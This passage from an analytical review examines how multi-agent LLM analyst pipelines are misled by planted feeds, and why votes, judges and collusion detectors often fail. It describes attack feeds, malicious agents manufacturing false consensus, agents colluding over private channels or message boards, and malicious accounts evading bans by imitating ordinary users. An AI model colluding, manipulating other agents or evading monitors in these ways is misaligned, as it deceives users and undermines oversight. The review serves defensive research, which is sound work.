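For w = 30% this gives 16%, so the vote roughly halves the error rate. When w is above 50%, the vote raises the error rate. The proprietary models in the text study accepted 74.4% of the target claims on average, and five independent analysts with that error rate would produce a false majority 89% of the time. If the five always erred together, they would do so 74.4% of the time.

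The first premise fails on composed feeds. Thirteen of the fourteen text models and ten of the twelve image models accepted more than half of their targets.

Comparing these predictions with the votes tests the second premise. Hu and colleagues accepted a claim when at least three of five runs of the same model endorsed it, and the resulting rates ranged from 59.6% to 75.0% across the four model families. These rates are well below 89%, but that benchmark is crude because it treats eight quite different models as one average model. The table applies the formula to each model separately and averages the results within families.

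| Family | Average acceptance, single runs | Majority acceptance if runs erred independently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | 76.9% | 90% |
| Claude (3 models) | 70.2% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 models) | 64.8% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (3 models) | 75.9% | 90% |

The highest observed rate is about equal to the lowest prediction, so the GPT and DeepSeek runs did not err independently. The evidence of this is weaker for Claude and Qwen2.5, because an observed rate near 75% would fit their predictions. Giving the six events equal weight would also lower the single-run averages by two to five points, so small gaps are weak evidence.

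Differences between targets also complicate the inference, because the formula assumes that every feed is equally misleading. Suppose that 60% of feeds mislead a model in 95% of runs and the other 40% mislead it in 20% of runs. Single runs then accept 65% of the claims. Even if the runs on each feed are independent, a majority of five accepts 62%, whereas the formula predicts 76% for a uniform rate of 65%. A vote rate close to the single-run rate therefore does not show that one run influenced another, because it can also arise when some feeds mislead the model nearly every time.

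The consequence is much the same for someone relying on the vote. With more runs, the majority rate in this example approaches 60%, the share of feeds that usually mislead the model. Fifty runs would show very reliably whether a feed misleads that model, but would provide no new evidence about who died first.

Requiring a unanimous vote would stop some errors. In the six illustrated text cases, it would have blocked the Sydney hostage count, which passed by three votes to two, and the Ottawa conversion claim, which passed by four to one. It would not have blocked the claims about Merabet, the Ferguson police and the Germanwings timestamp, each of which won all five votes. The rule would also reject some supported claims. If single runs accept a supported claim 96% of the time and err independently, all five accept it only 82% of the time.

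### Votes and judges in the image study

The image study allows a closer comparison because Hu and colleagues report the first response, the majority vote of five and the judge's decision for the same 544 feeds. Every target in the table was false.

| Model that wrote the reports | Judge | First response accepted | Majority accepted | Judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Not recorded | 71.1% | 73.7% | 57.5% |
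| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.4 | 61.0% | 60.3% | 47.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 | 66.4% | 66.9% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.4 | 61.9% | 63.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 48.2% | 48.0% | 35.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 64.2% | 63.6% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.0% | 77.0% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.0% | 77.9% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9% | 78.5% | 76.7% |
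| InternVL3.5-8B | InternVL3.5-14B | 64.2% | 65.1% | 56.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | InternVL3.5-14B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 45.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | InternVL3.5-14B | 66.5% | 69.7% | 63.4% |

The effect of voting on acceptance ranged from a drop of less than one percentage point to a rise of about three. If the rate had been uniform and errors independent, voting would have raised Qwen3-VL-4B's acceptance from 77% to 92%.

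Judges did better, but they still accepted between 35.3% and 76.7% of the attacks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 cut acceptance by 13 to 22 percentage points, and the two open-weight judges cut it by 2 to 8. Each recorded judge reviewed only reports from its own developer's models, so the better results could reflect better judges or reports that were easier to correct. The judges were also told to assess whether the evidence warranted the claim. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 48.2% of the claims as a victim and 35.3% when it judged its own reports, and the change of instruction may explain part of that drop. A judge that had merely become more reluctant to accept any claim would also lower the acceptance rate.

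The text study's judge saw the feed and the five open reports but not the analysts' verdicts on the target. It accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the claims, a little below the rate for the vote.

The January paper describes this judge as high-level, but it was DeepSeek-R1-14B, a distilled model that had accepted 76.8% of the targets when tested as a victim. Its lower rates as a judge may not be an improvement, because its average as a victim falls to 69.2% if the six events are weighted equally. The text study also had no condition in which the judge read the feed without the reports, so its results do not show whether the analysts misled the judge or the feed misled it directly.

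### How reports move a judge

The image results provide an accidental test of that question. All the victims saw identical feeds, so when one judge reviewed several victims, only the reports changed. As a judge, InternVL3.5-14B accepted 45.4% of the claims with its own reports, 56.2% with the 8B model's and 63.4% with the 38B model's. The 95% intervals for the lowest and highest figures do not overlap. On its own, InternVL3.5-14B accepted 47.2%, so the 38B model's reports appear to have led it into errors it would otherwise have avoided.

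The Qwen and Claude judges also accepted more claims when the model that wrote the reports had accepted more, though over narrower ranges. GPT-5.4, however, accepted slightly fewer claims from GPT-6 Luna than from GPT-5.6 Terra, although GPT-6 Luna had made more errors.

Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled test on 72 emergency-response cases, with Qwen3-VL-8B as both victim and judge. The published percentages convert to the following counts.

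| Final decision | False claims accepted (of 72) | Accepted with confidence of at least 0.8 | Victim's 53 errors corrected | Victim's 19 correct rejections reversed | True claims rejected (of 72) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim alone | 53 | 53 | – | – | 6 |
| Majority of five | 57 | – | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Judge with feed only | 53 | 53 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Judge with feed and verdicts | 50 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
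| Judge with feed and full reports | 49 | 49 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The judge that saw only the feed accepted 8 of the 19 targets that the victim had rejected (42.11%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 67%. The judge also corrected eight of the victim's errors, so this second reading by the same model changed 16 answers but left the number of correct answers the same.

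The judge overruled the victim less often when it had more information about the victim's answer. It reversed 16 decisions when it saw only the feed, 11 when it also saw the victim's verdicts, and 8 when it saw the full reports. Compared with the feed alone, full reports led to six fewer new errors and two fewer corrections, so the total number of errors fell slightly. But a judge that mostly follows the victim cannot provide much protection when the victim is wrong about nearly three quarters of the claims.

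Adding the victim's confidence and rationales to its verdicts reduced the judge's errors from 50 to 49, but raised high-confidence acceptance from 30.56% to 68.06% of the cases. Hu and colleagues present this as a sign that a misled agent's explanations lend credibility to the false claim. However, the judge accepted 73.61% with high confidence when it saw no reports at all. Bare verdicts made it less confident, and the full reports restored most of that confidence. The victim had been highly confident in all 53 of its errors, so the judge may have copied its confidence scores. Supplying the rationales without the scores would separate the effect of the explanations from that of the scores.

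### Shared errors across models

Using five different models instead of five runs of one model might avoid shared blind spots. Most research on this uses ordinary test questions, and the results are discouraging.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but more accurate models also did, even when they came from different developers.

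A difference in brand is weak evidence that two models are independent. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a stronger pattern, in which models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

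Forecasts show the same problem on questions about uncertain events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers might have leaked into training data made almost no difference. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. For k forecasters whose errors are equally large and have correlation ρ, the average is as accurate as that of

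k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. Three models at 0.77 are worth about 1.2, while three people at 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

These measures do not carry over directly to analyst agents. With a yes-or-no verdict, two wrong analysts must give the same answer, so Kim and colleagues' measure would always be 100%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that would work better. Among pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, it calculates the share in which both are wrong in the same way. This share needs a baseline, because two independent analysts that each accept 74.4% of false claims would score 59% by chance. The paper estimates a baseline for each pair of models by using the other models to predict how often wrong answers coincide.

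The Liverpool group could apply this measure to its existing image data, because all twelve models judged the same feeds. It could also calculate how often a vote among different models accepts a false claim. Each published vote combines runs of a single model.

Kim and colleagues also had one model grade others by treating its own answers as correct. This judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own developer, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same error. Every recorded judge in the image study came from the same developer as its victims, so a judge from another developer might do better on composed feeds.

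### Debate between readers

Debate lets agents answer one another's arguments before they decide. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work by Du and colleagues in which debate improved reasoning and factual accuracy, but none of the three Liverpool studies tested it as a defence. The studies used a similar process on the attackers' side, where rounds of criticism made the feeds more misleading.

The Sydney case shows how debate could help by letting dissenters question the majority, which a vote does not allow. Two of the five analysts rejected the claim that there were 13 hostages. If one of them had asked whether everyone counted was a hostage, the other three would have had to find a post that answered the question.

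But the majority might also persuade them. In the closest experiment, the one by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, a model argued for a wrong answer and became more persuasive when it shared its reasoning. A misled analyst would argue just as hard, believing its answer was right. Hu and colleagues also cite research on human groups in which social influence increased confidence without improving collective accuracy.

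Debate is also limited when analysts share the same feed, because none of them can supply the missing fact. The best result would be agreement that the posts leave the question open. A useful test would have analysts debate both supported and unsupported feeds, and count how many correct dissenters give in and how many mistaken analysts change their minds.

### From a guess to a checked fact

A conclusion can seem better supported after each step of a pipeline even though the evidence stays the same. One analyst writes that Merabet was the first victim and cites posts from seven publishers. Four other analysts write something similar. The vote reduces the five answers to "accepted", so a unanimous result looks the same as the three-to-two split in the Sydney case. The judge then approves the claim, and the user receives a conclusion that appears to have passed two checks.

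In January, Hu and colleagues assumed that the victims' conclusions persuade a downstream agent much more than the raw posts do. The later image test does not support this as a general rule, since the judge accepted 53 of 72 claims with the feed alone and 49 with the full reports. The InternVL results suggest that reports do raise acceptance when they come from a model that is easier to mislead than the judge.

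The January model also lets the victims' conclusions return to the public channel, where other agents read them. No experiment has tested this loop, because the studies stop after a single review. The loop could cause particular trouble for the Grounded Monitor, because a published report asserting that Merabet died first would count as a grounding post and silence the alarm. None of the original posts counts as one.

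A developer could prevent this by marking agent-written posts and refusing to count them as grounds unless they cite an original source that establishes the claim. The returning report is also easier for an ordinary fact-checker to catch because, unlike the original posts, it contains a false statement.

### Restoring independence

One remedy is to hide the analysts' rationales from the judge. In the controlled test, this made almost no difference to the number of errors, but it lowered the judge's confidence. A pipeline that acted only on verdicts with at least 0.8 confidence would have let through 22 of the 72 false claims when the judge saw bare verdicts, and 49 when it saw full reports. The study does not include the number of true claims that would also have fallen below 0.8. Hiding the reports completely does not solve the problem when the judge has the same weakness as the analysts,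 as the feed-only result shows.

Giving the analysts different sources addresses the problem more directly. One might search X, another Reddit, and others local news, official statements and original recordings. Suppose colluders can plant a feed in each source independently, with the same fixed probability. An analyst accepts the false claim 74.4% of the time after reading a planted feed and never after reading a clean source. The table compares five analysts that share a source and always err together with five that each have their own.

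| Chance that colluders reach a source | False majority, one shared source | False majority, five separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 3% |
| 50% | 37% | 27% |
| 100% | 74% | 89% |

Separate sources help a great deal when the colluders can reach only a few of them. When they reach all five, separation makes the vote worse, because each analyst is then wrong more often than right. The calculation also overstates the benefit of separation, because sources copy one another. A local news site may have taken its account from the same posts on X, so two analysts would have different links to one origin.

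Splitting a single feed among the analysts would not give them independent sources either. It might break up the misleading combination, since no analyst would see all seven posts, but it would equally separate two honest posts that establish a claim only when read together.

The January paper compares its majority vote to X's Community Notes, but Community Notes publishes a note only when contributors who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful. A similar rule for agents would give more weight to agreement between models that usually make different mistakes, and little to agreement among five runs of one model. But even models that make different mistakes would be reading the same posts, so their agreement would be better evidence about what the posts suggest than about what happened.

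The third remedy is to record the evidence behind each report. Hu and colleagues propose noting which posts support a conclusion and which connections the agent added. A judge could then count separate sources instead of reports. In the Merabet case, it would find five reports based on the same seven posts, plus one added assumption, that nobody had died earlier. The record would also keep the vote's margin and the dissenters' reasons, so a later reader could see that a claim had passed three votes to two.

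Nobody has measured whether judges make better decisions with these records. The controlled test could easily include a condition in which the judge receives the verdicts and a list of the posts each analyst used, but no rationales. Even an accurate list would identify only the accounts that published the posts. It would show that five analysts had relied on seven accounts, but not that one operator ran all seven.

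## Coordination: detecting planted feeds and colluding agents

If a judge agent could detect that one operator had chosen all seven *Charlie Hebdo* posts, it could count them as one source. This would not establish who died first, but it would be a good reason to distrust a conclusion that the posts only suggest. A defender could look for signs of the operator in the feed or in the accounts' behaviour. Researchers have tried both, but most work on colluding agents addresses a different problem, in which groups inside a system push a wrong answer.

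### Detectors that read the feed

In the image study, Hu and colleagues placed a detector, Claude Haiku 5.5, in front of the victim model. The detector gave each feed a suspicion score, and the system blocked any feed that reached a threshold fixed beforehand on development data. They tested the detector on single images, single images with their captions, and the whole sequence. When it scored items separately, the feed's score was the highest item score.

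Each attack feed had a benign counterpart from the same recording, matched as far as possible for length, visual content, caption style and publisher details. The same photograph could appear in both, so the detector had to recognise how each feed used it. The test covered only sports training footage, with 42 attack feeds and, judging by the percentages, 42 benign ones.

| What the detector read | AUROC | Attack feeds blocked | Benign feeds blocked | Attacks the victim still accepted |
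|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | 0.51 | 4 (9.52%) | 5 (11.90%) | 34 (80.95%) |
| Single images with captions | 0.51 | 3 (7.14%) | 3 (7.14%) | 34 (80.95%) |
| The whole sequence | 0.63 | 9 (21.43%) | 4 (9.52%) | 32 (76.19%) |

Scoring items separately worked no better than guessing, even though not every item was accurate. Nine of these 42 attack feeds had failed the study's audit of images and captions, but the detector that read images with captions blocked only three. Claude Haiku 5.5 did both the audit and the detection, so the difference probably comes from the task. The audit applied specific rules, while the detector made a general judgement of suspicion.

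Reading the whole sequence helped a little. With so few feeds, a rough 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.63 is about 0.51 to 0.75, so the true value could be close to chance. Hu and colleagues also warn that part of the gain may come from the timestamps shown in the feed rather than from recognising deception. The benign feeds kept the frames in their original order, so a detector could also score well by noticing a scrambled sequence. That cue would be less reliable on a real platform, where honest posts often arrive out of order too. Giving both kinds of feed the same timestamps and scrambling some of the benign ones would show how much these cues matter.

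The sequence detector blocked nine attacks, but at most five of them would have succeeded if all three rows use the same victim responses. With captions, the detector blocked three attacks and left 34 acceptances, so the victim would have accepted at most 37 attacks without a detector. The sequence detector left 32 acceptances, five fewer than that maximum.

If 1 feed in 100 were an attack, only about 2% of the sequence detector's alarms would be for real attacks, and every false alarm would block a whole feed of accurate posts. The Grounded Monitor, which caught 91.1% of attack feeds in its text test, works from a specific claim, which gives a model much more information than a general search for suspicious composition does.

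### Watching who supports whom

Most defences against colluding agents are for systems in which several agents discuss a problem and an attacker controls some of them. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied five agents, two of them malicious, that discussed each question for up to three rounds. The malicious pair could endorse each other to create a false consensus, discredit one honest agent, or reject everything outsiders said. These attacks produced a wrong answer in 43% to 54% of cases on average, depending on the attack and the model, compared with 27% to 47% when the two attackers acted independently.

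GroupGuard's auditor agent labels every message as support, questioning or information, and draws a graph of who supports and questions whom. It then looks for groups whose members back one another. For a group C with |C| members, it calculates

loyalty(C) = (total weight of support between members) / [|C|(|C| − 1)].

The denominator of the loyalty score is the number of ordered pairs of agents in the group. If two agents each support the other with a weight of 1, their loyalty is 2/2, or 1. The suspicion score for a false consensus combines loyalty with the strength of the group's attacks on outsiders who disagree.

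Honest agents may also support one another when they are right, so the system tests its suspects with honeypot questions, which are multiple-choice questions with options graded from benign to malicious. It selects questions that malicious and honest agents answered very differently in a simulation in which each agent's role was known. If the answers confirm the suspicion, the system cuts all the suspect's outgoing links.

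Adding the questions raised detection accuracy against false consensus from 63.4% with the graph alone to 83.2%. Average accuracy across the three attacks and three models ranged from 71.2% to 88.0%. If accuracy is measured per agent, a detector that cleared all five agents every time would score 60%.

GroupGuard beats G-Safeguard, an earlier detector that needs training data, by an average of about one percentage point. Even that comparison may not be fair, because the systems may have been scored differently. All 45 of GroupGuard's scores on individual datasets are whole percentages, which is what you would get from 100 questions with one outcome each. The scores of AutoDefense, another system in the comparison, are all multiples of 0.2, which is what you would get from five outcomes per question.

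### Checking sentences and adjusting trust

Other defences judge agents by what they assert. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, present STAR, which splits each reply into sentences and has a language model judge whether each one is factually correct. The model also gives a confidence, ρ, between 0 and 1. An agent's suspicion score adds up the confidences of the sentences marked wrong:

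Ω = Σ ρₘ, for every sentence m marked wrong.

Two sentences marked wrong with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 give a score of 1.5. If the score exceeds a threshold, STAR adds corrections to the reply before other agents read it and excludes the agent from the final vote.

Luo and colleagues also used five agents, two of them malicious, and three rounds of discussion. The attackers adapted to each other's arguments. Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, STAR raised the share of correct answers under coordinated attack from 30.3% to 69.6%, and cut the share matching the attackers' chosen answer from 67.2% to 19.2%. Correcting the replies mattered most. Average accuracy fell to 42.5% without that step, but only to 62.7% when STAR corrected replies and let suspects vote. STAR identified more than 70% of malicious agents in every setting, though this figure doesn't count any honest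 agents it flagged by mistake. It also roughly doubled token use.

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, reduces an unreliable agent's influence gradually. An external verifier checks each claim, and an agent whose share of false claims is H gets the trust weight

w = 1 / (1 + λH),

where λ sets how much errors count. With λ = 2, an agent that is wrong in half its claims has half the influence of one that makes no errors. The system disconnects any agent whose error rate passes a fixed limit.

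In the tests, six agents built on three models discussed 1,317 factual questions for five rounds. When two compromised agents made matching false claims, the defence cut the rate of false claims from 9.7% to 6.1% and raised accuracy from 90.3% to 92.8%. Without the defence, the rate was higher with one compromised agent (12.8%) than with the coordinated pair, so the experiment is weak evidence that coordination made the attack worse. Corrupting the verifier did the most damage, with false claims at 16.4% without the defence and 9.2% with it.

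Jamshidi describes the overall effect as a shift from self-sustaining errors to "controlled attenuation". The preprint's amplification factor, the error rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first, fell from 1.34 to 1.08, so errors still grew slightly during the discussion.

### Following an error through the system

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how one error spreads among agents that reuse each other's output. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the error by round t, then

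sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + [1 − sᵢ(t)]fᵢ(t).

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round, and fᵢ is the chance that at least one of the agents it reads passes the error on. While few agents hold the error, it spreads if

βρ(A) > δ.

β is the chance of transmission across one link. ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the matrix of links, which measures how strongly the network feeds back into itself. Five agents that all read one another have a spectral radius of 4. With the values that Xie and colleagues fitted to a decentralised network, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, βρ(A) would be 1.48, so an error would spread easily.

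The same formula would make the Liverpool pipeline look safer than it is. The five analysts don't read one another, the judge reads all of them, and the judge sends nothing back. A network without loops has a spectral radius of 0, so the formula predicts no early amplification. Yet all five analysts can pick up the same error from the feed.

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that records where each claim came from as agents exchange messages, and intervenes when an error spreads. It kept the injected error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Their definition of an error includes any claim that the available evidence does not support, even if nobody can show it is false, so it covers narrative overfitting. The defence could in principle stop "Merabet was the first victim" from passing from an analyst to the judge. It would first have to detect that the posts do not establish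 the claim, which is also the difficult step for a link checker.

### Measuring collusion by its cost

An audit can also detect collusion from its effects, without finding a false sentence or a hidden message. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, give agents a shared task with a numerical joint score F, such as allocating software tickets or transferring hospital patients. A coalition of at least two agents is Δ-collusive if

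F(normal outcome) − F(outcome with the coalition's choices) ≥ Δ.

If the group normally scores 100 and the coalition's choices lower it to 85, the coalition counts as collusive for any threshold Δ up to 15. Two incompetent agents could cause the same loss, so a loss alone does not show that agents conspired. The researchers therefore also have a language model read the agents' conversations.

Nakamura and colleagues then gave some of the agents a private channel without telling them to misuse it, and most of the models they tested tended to collude. In other runs, agents planned in their messages to collude but often then chose ordinary actions. A monitor that read only the messages would have flagged harm that never happened, while one that measured only the score would have missed the plan. The researchers cite METR's report on the 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging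 Face as a real example of agents coordinating through message boards for a purpose other than their task.

To apply this definition to a planted feed, a defender must know how accurate the analyst's report would have been without the colluders' posts. Researchers can measure that in an experiment because they know what happened. A defender cannot calculate the loss in the first hours after a real attack, when nobody knows what happened.

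### From colluding members to outside publishers

The feed detector is the only defence in the table whose tests used true posts arranged to mislead.

| Defence | Where the attackers are | Main warning sign | Attack used in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed detector (Hu and colleagues) | Outside the system | Suspicious composition | True posts arranged around a false claim |
| GroupGuard (Tao and colleagues) | Among the agents | Mutual support and hostility to outsiders | Group pressure towards a wrong answer |
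| STAR (Luo and colleagues) | Among the agents | False sentences | Coordinated false arguments |
| Trust weights (Jamshidi) | Among the agents | False claims | Matching false claims |
| Claim ancestry (Xie and colleagues) | Inside or outside | A spreading false or unsupported claim | One injected error |
| Colosseum (Nakamura and colleagues) | Among the agents | Loss of joint score | A coalition with its own goal |

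The attackers' position matters because a defence can only support claims about interactions it can observe, as Yang and colleagues point out in their survey. An analyst agent sees what the publishers posted, but not how they coordinated. If a developer added the seven Merabet publishers to GroupGuard's graph anyway, their loyalty score would be zero (0/42), because none of the posts endorses another. The developer also couldn't make strangers on a public platform answer honeypot questions.

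GroupGuard might instead flag the honest analysts. If the five analysts in the Sydney case had discussed the hostage count, the three that accepted it might well have supported one another and questioned the two dissenters, which is the pattern GroupGuard treats as a false consensus. The honeypot questions should then clear those three, since they have no malicious aim, but the false claim would remain in the discussion.

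STAR and the trust weights depend on finding false claims. An accurate verifier would find none in the Merabet publishers' posts, so every publisher would have a suspicion score of 0 and a trust weight of 1. Jamshidi's measure counts a claim as an error only if it is both unsupported and incorrect, so a true claim that the posts fail to establish would never lower anyone's weight.

The analyst's report does contain a false sentence, so a developer could run STAR on the reports instead. In a similarly structured example from Luo and colleagues, an agent argues that a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium because of the building, not the concert. STAR passed the two sentences before this conclusion and marked only the conclusion wrong, but with a confidence of just 0.40. That question needs only common sense. STAR's verifier doesn't use external sources, so it couldn't check who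 died first in an attack this morning. If it did catch the error, STAR would exclude an honest analyst from the vote, and if all five analysts had made the same mistake, nobody would be left to vote.

Several of these defences also need time. Trust weights depend on an agent's record of errors, and GroupGuard tests for the targeted discrediting of an agent by checking whether support for that agent has fallen. A planted feed can mislead an analyst in one reading, before any such record exists.

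Results for two attackers among five agents would not transfer to an open system, where someone who can open more accounts can change the share of attackers. Yang and colleagues note that any claim about a tolerable share in such a system depends on who counts as a participant and how the system admits them.

These defences work better after an analyst has accepted the claim. Once the analyst's report circulates, an identifiable agent is asserting something false, and other agents may repeat it over several rounds. Recording where each agent got the claim would then help to trace the copies, and a correction could stop more agents from adopting it, provided somebody has found out what happened.

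### Colluding accounts in a simulated network

A platform can watch the publishers for much longer than an analyst agent can. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), Ren, Xie and colleagues simulated a social network with 900 ordinary accounts and 100 malicious ones, all run by language models. The malicious accounts tried to spread false news stories and shared notes on what had worked. Some groups had a leader that assigned tasks, while in others members watched and imitated one another. The groups without a leader did more harm, which the researchers attribute to their more varied behaviour.

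The researchers then tried three countermeasures. The most effective was to put a warning on every post by a malicious account from halfway through the simulation. This sharply slowed the spread of misinformation, although the malicious accounts responded by publishing many more new posts and wording them more carefully. The result is a best case because the test assumed that the platform could identify every malicious post. Showing ordinary users factual material in advance helped less.

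The third countermeasure was to ban accounts. GPT-4 reviewed the activity of 100 accounts at a time, and the platform removed those it judged malicious. Average accuracy was about 94.7% at the second check and 91.3% at the tenth. A detector that banned nobody would be right about 90% of the time, because a group of 100 would contain about ten malicious accounts. By the tenth check, GPT-4 was only slightly more accurate than that. The surviving accounts had seen others disappear and had begun to imitate ordinary users, and the detector caught a smaller share of malicious accounts over time.

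Accuracy also doesn't show who the errors harm. An accuracy of 94.7% means 5.3 errors per group. GPT-4 could have missed about half the malicious accounts and banned no honest ones, or caught every malicious account and banned about 6% of the honest ones. A platform might accept the first outcome but not the second.

Ren and colleagues also grouped the 1,000 accounts into 20 clusters, using the agents' written reflections on their own behaviour. They highlight one cluster of mainly harmful users, one of mainly benign users and one that mixed the two, so banning whole clusters would remove some benign users. A real platform would not normally see these reflections for accounts run by others, and would have to rely on posts, timing and connections.

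The best countermeasure in the simulation would be harder to use against a planted feed. The simulated accounts spread false stories, so a warning that a post was misleading could refer to a specific falsehood. The Merabet posts are true, so the platform could not accurately label them false. It could truthfully add that a post does not establish who died first, but only if it already knew which conclusion readers were likely to draw.

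### Coordinated accounts and genuine communities

Platforms can look for accounts that repeatedly act together, for example by sharing the same link within seconds or repeating the same phrase. Repeated coincidences are stronger evidence of coordination than a single one. Suppose two accounts each comment on 5% of news events, independently. On average, they would both comment on the same event only once in 400 events. If they did so ten times in 100 events, chance would be a very poor explanation.

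A planted feed contains fewer signals for this kind of detector. Each publisher contributes a different part of the story, so there may be no repeated text to match. Accounts that appear together only once look much like any other group of people who posted about the same event.

Accounts that keep appearing together often do so for innocent reasons. Reporters on a local newspaper post about the same events for years, usually within minutes of one another. Volunteers who share flood warnings, football supporters, and the separate accounts of one police force do much the same. A detector that links these accounts has correctly found coordination, but coordination doesn't prove that anyone is deceiving readers.

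As with feeds, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections, because honest accounts far outnumber colluding ones. Genuine communities would probably account for a disproportionate share of these errors, because their members do act together.

The simulation cannot measure this problem well because its ordinary accounts began with random connections and had no clubs, newsrooms or neighbourhood groups. The detector therefore never had to distinguish colluders from people who coordinate openly. The Liverpool studies have a different limitation, because their simulated publishers lacked the months of activity that an account-level detector would examine.

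Shared devices or payment details can be evidence that one operator controls several supposedly separate accounts. Such evidence would distinguish a Sybil group from a newsroom much better than similar behaviour does. The platform may have it, but an analyst agent reading public posts does not. The platform could warn the agent that certain accounts may share an operator, without revealing the private data behind the warning.

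An analyst agent warned that accounts are linked could count them as one source without discarding any of their posts. If the warning were wrong and the accounts belonged to reporters at the same newspaper, little would be lost, since their posts may well share a source anyway. An official statement among the posts could still establish the claim, because its value doesn't depend on how many accounts agree with it. Suspending the accounts on the same evidence is much harder to justify, because it silences people who may have posted only accurate reports.

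Researchers could test this approach by adding two groups to a simulated network. Colluders would publish a planted feed, and a newsroom's reporters would publish the same posts under their own names. Because the posts would be identical, only the accounts' histories could separate the groups. They should record how often the detector links the accounts within each group, and whether counting linked accounts as one source changes what the analyst reports.
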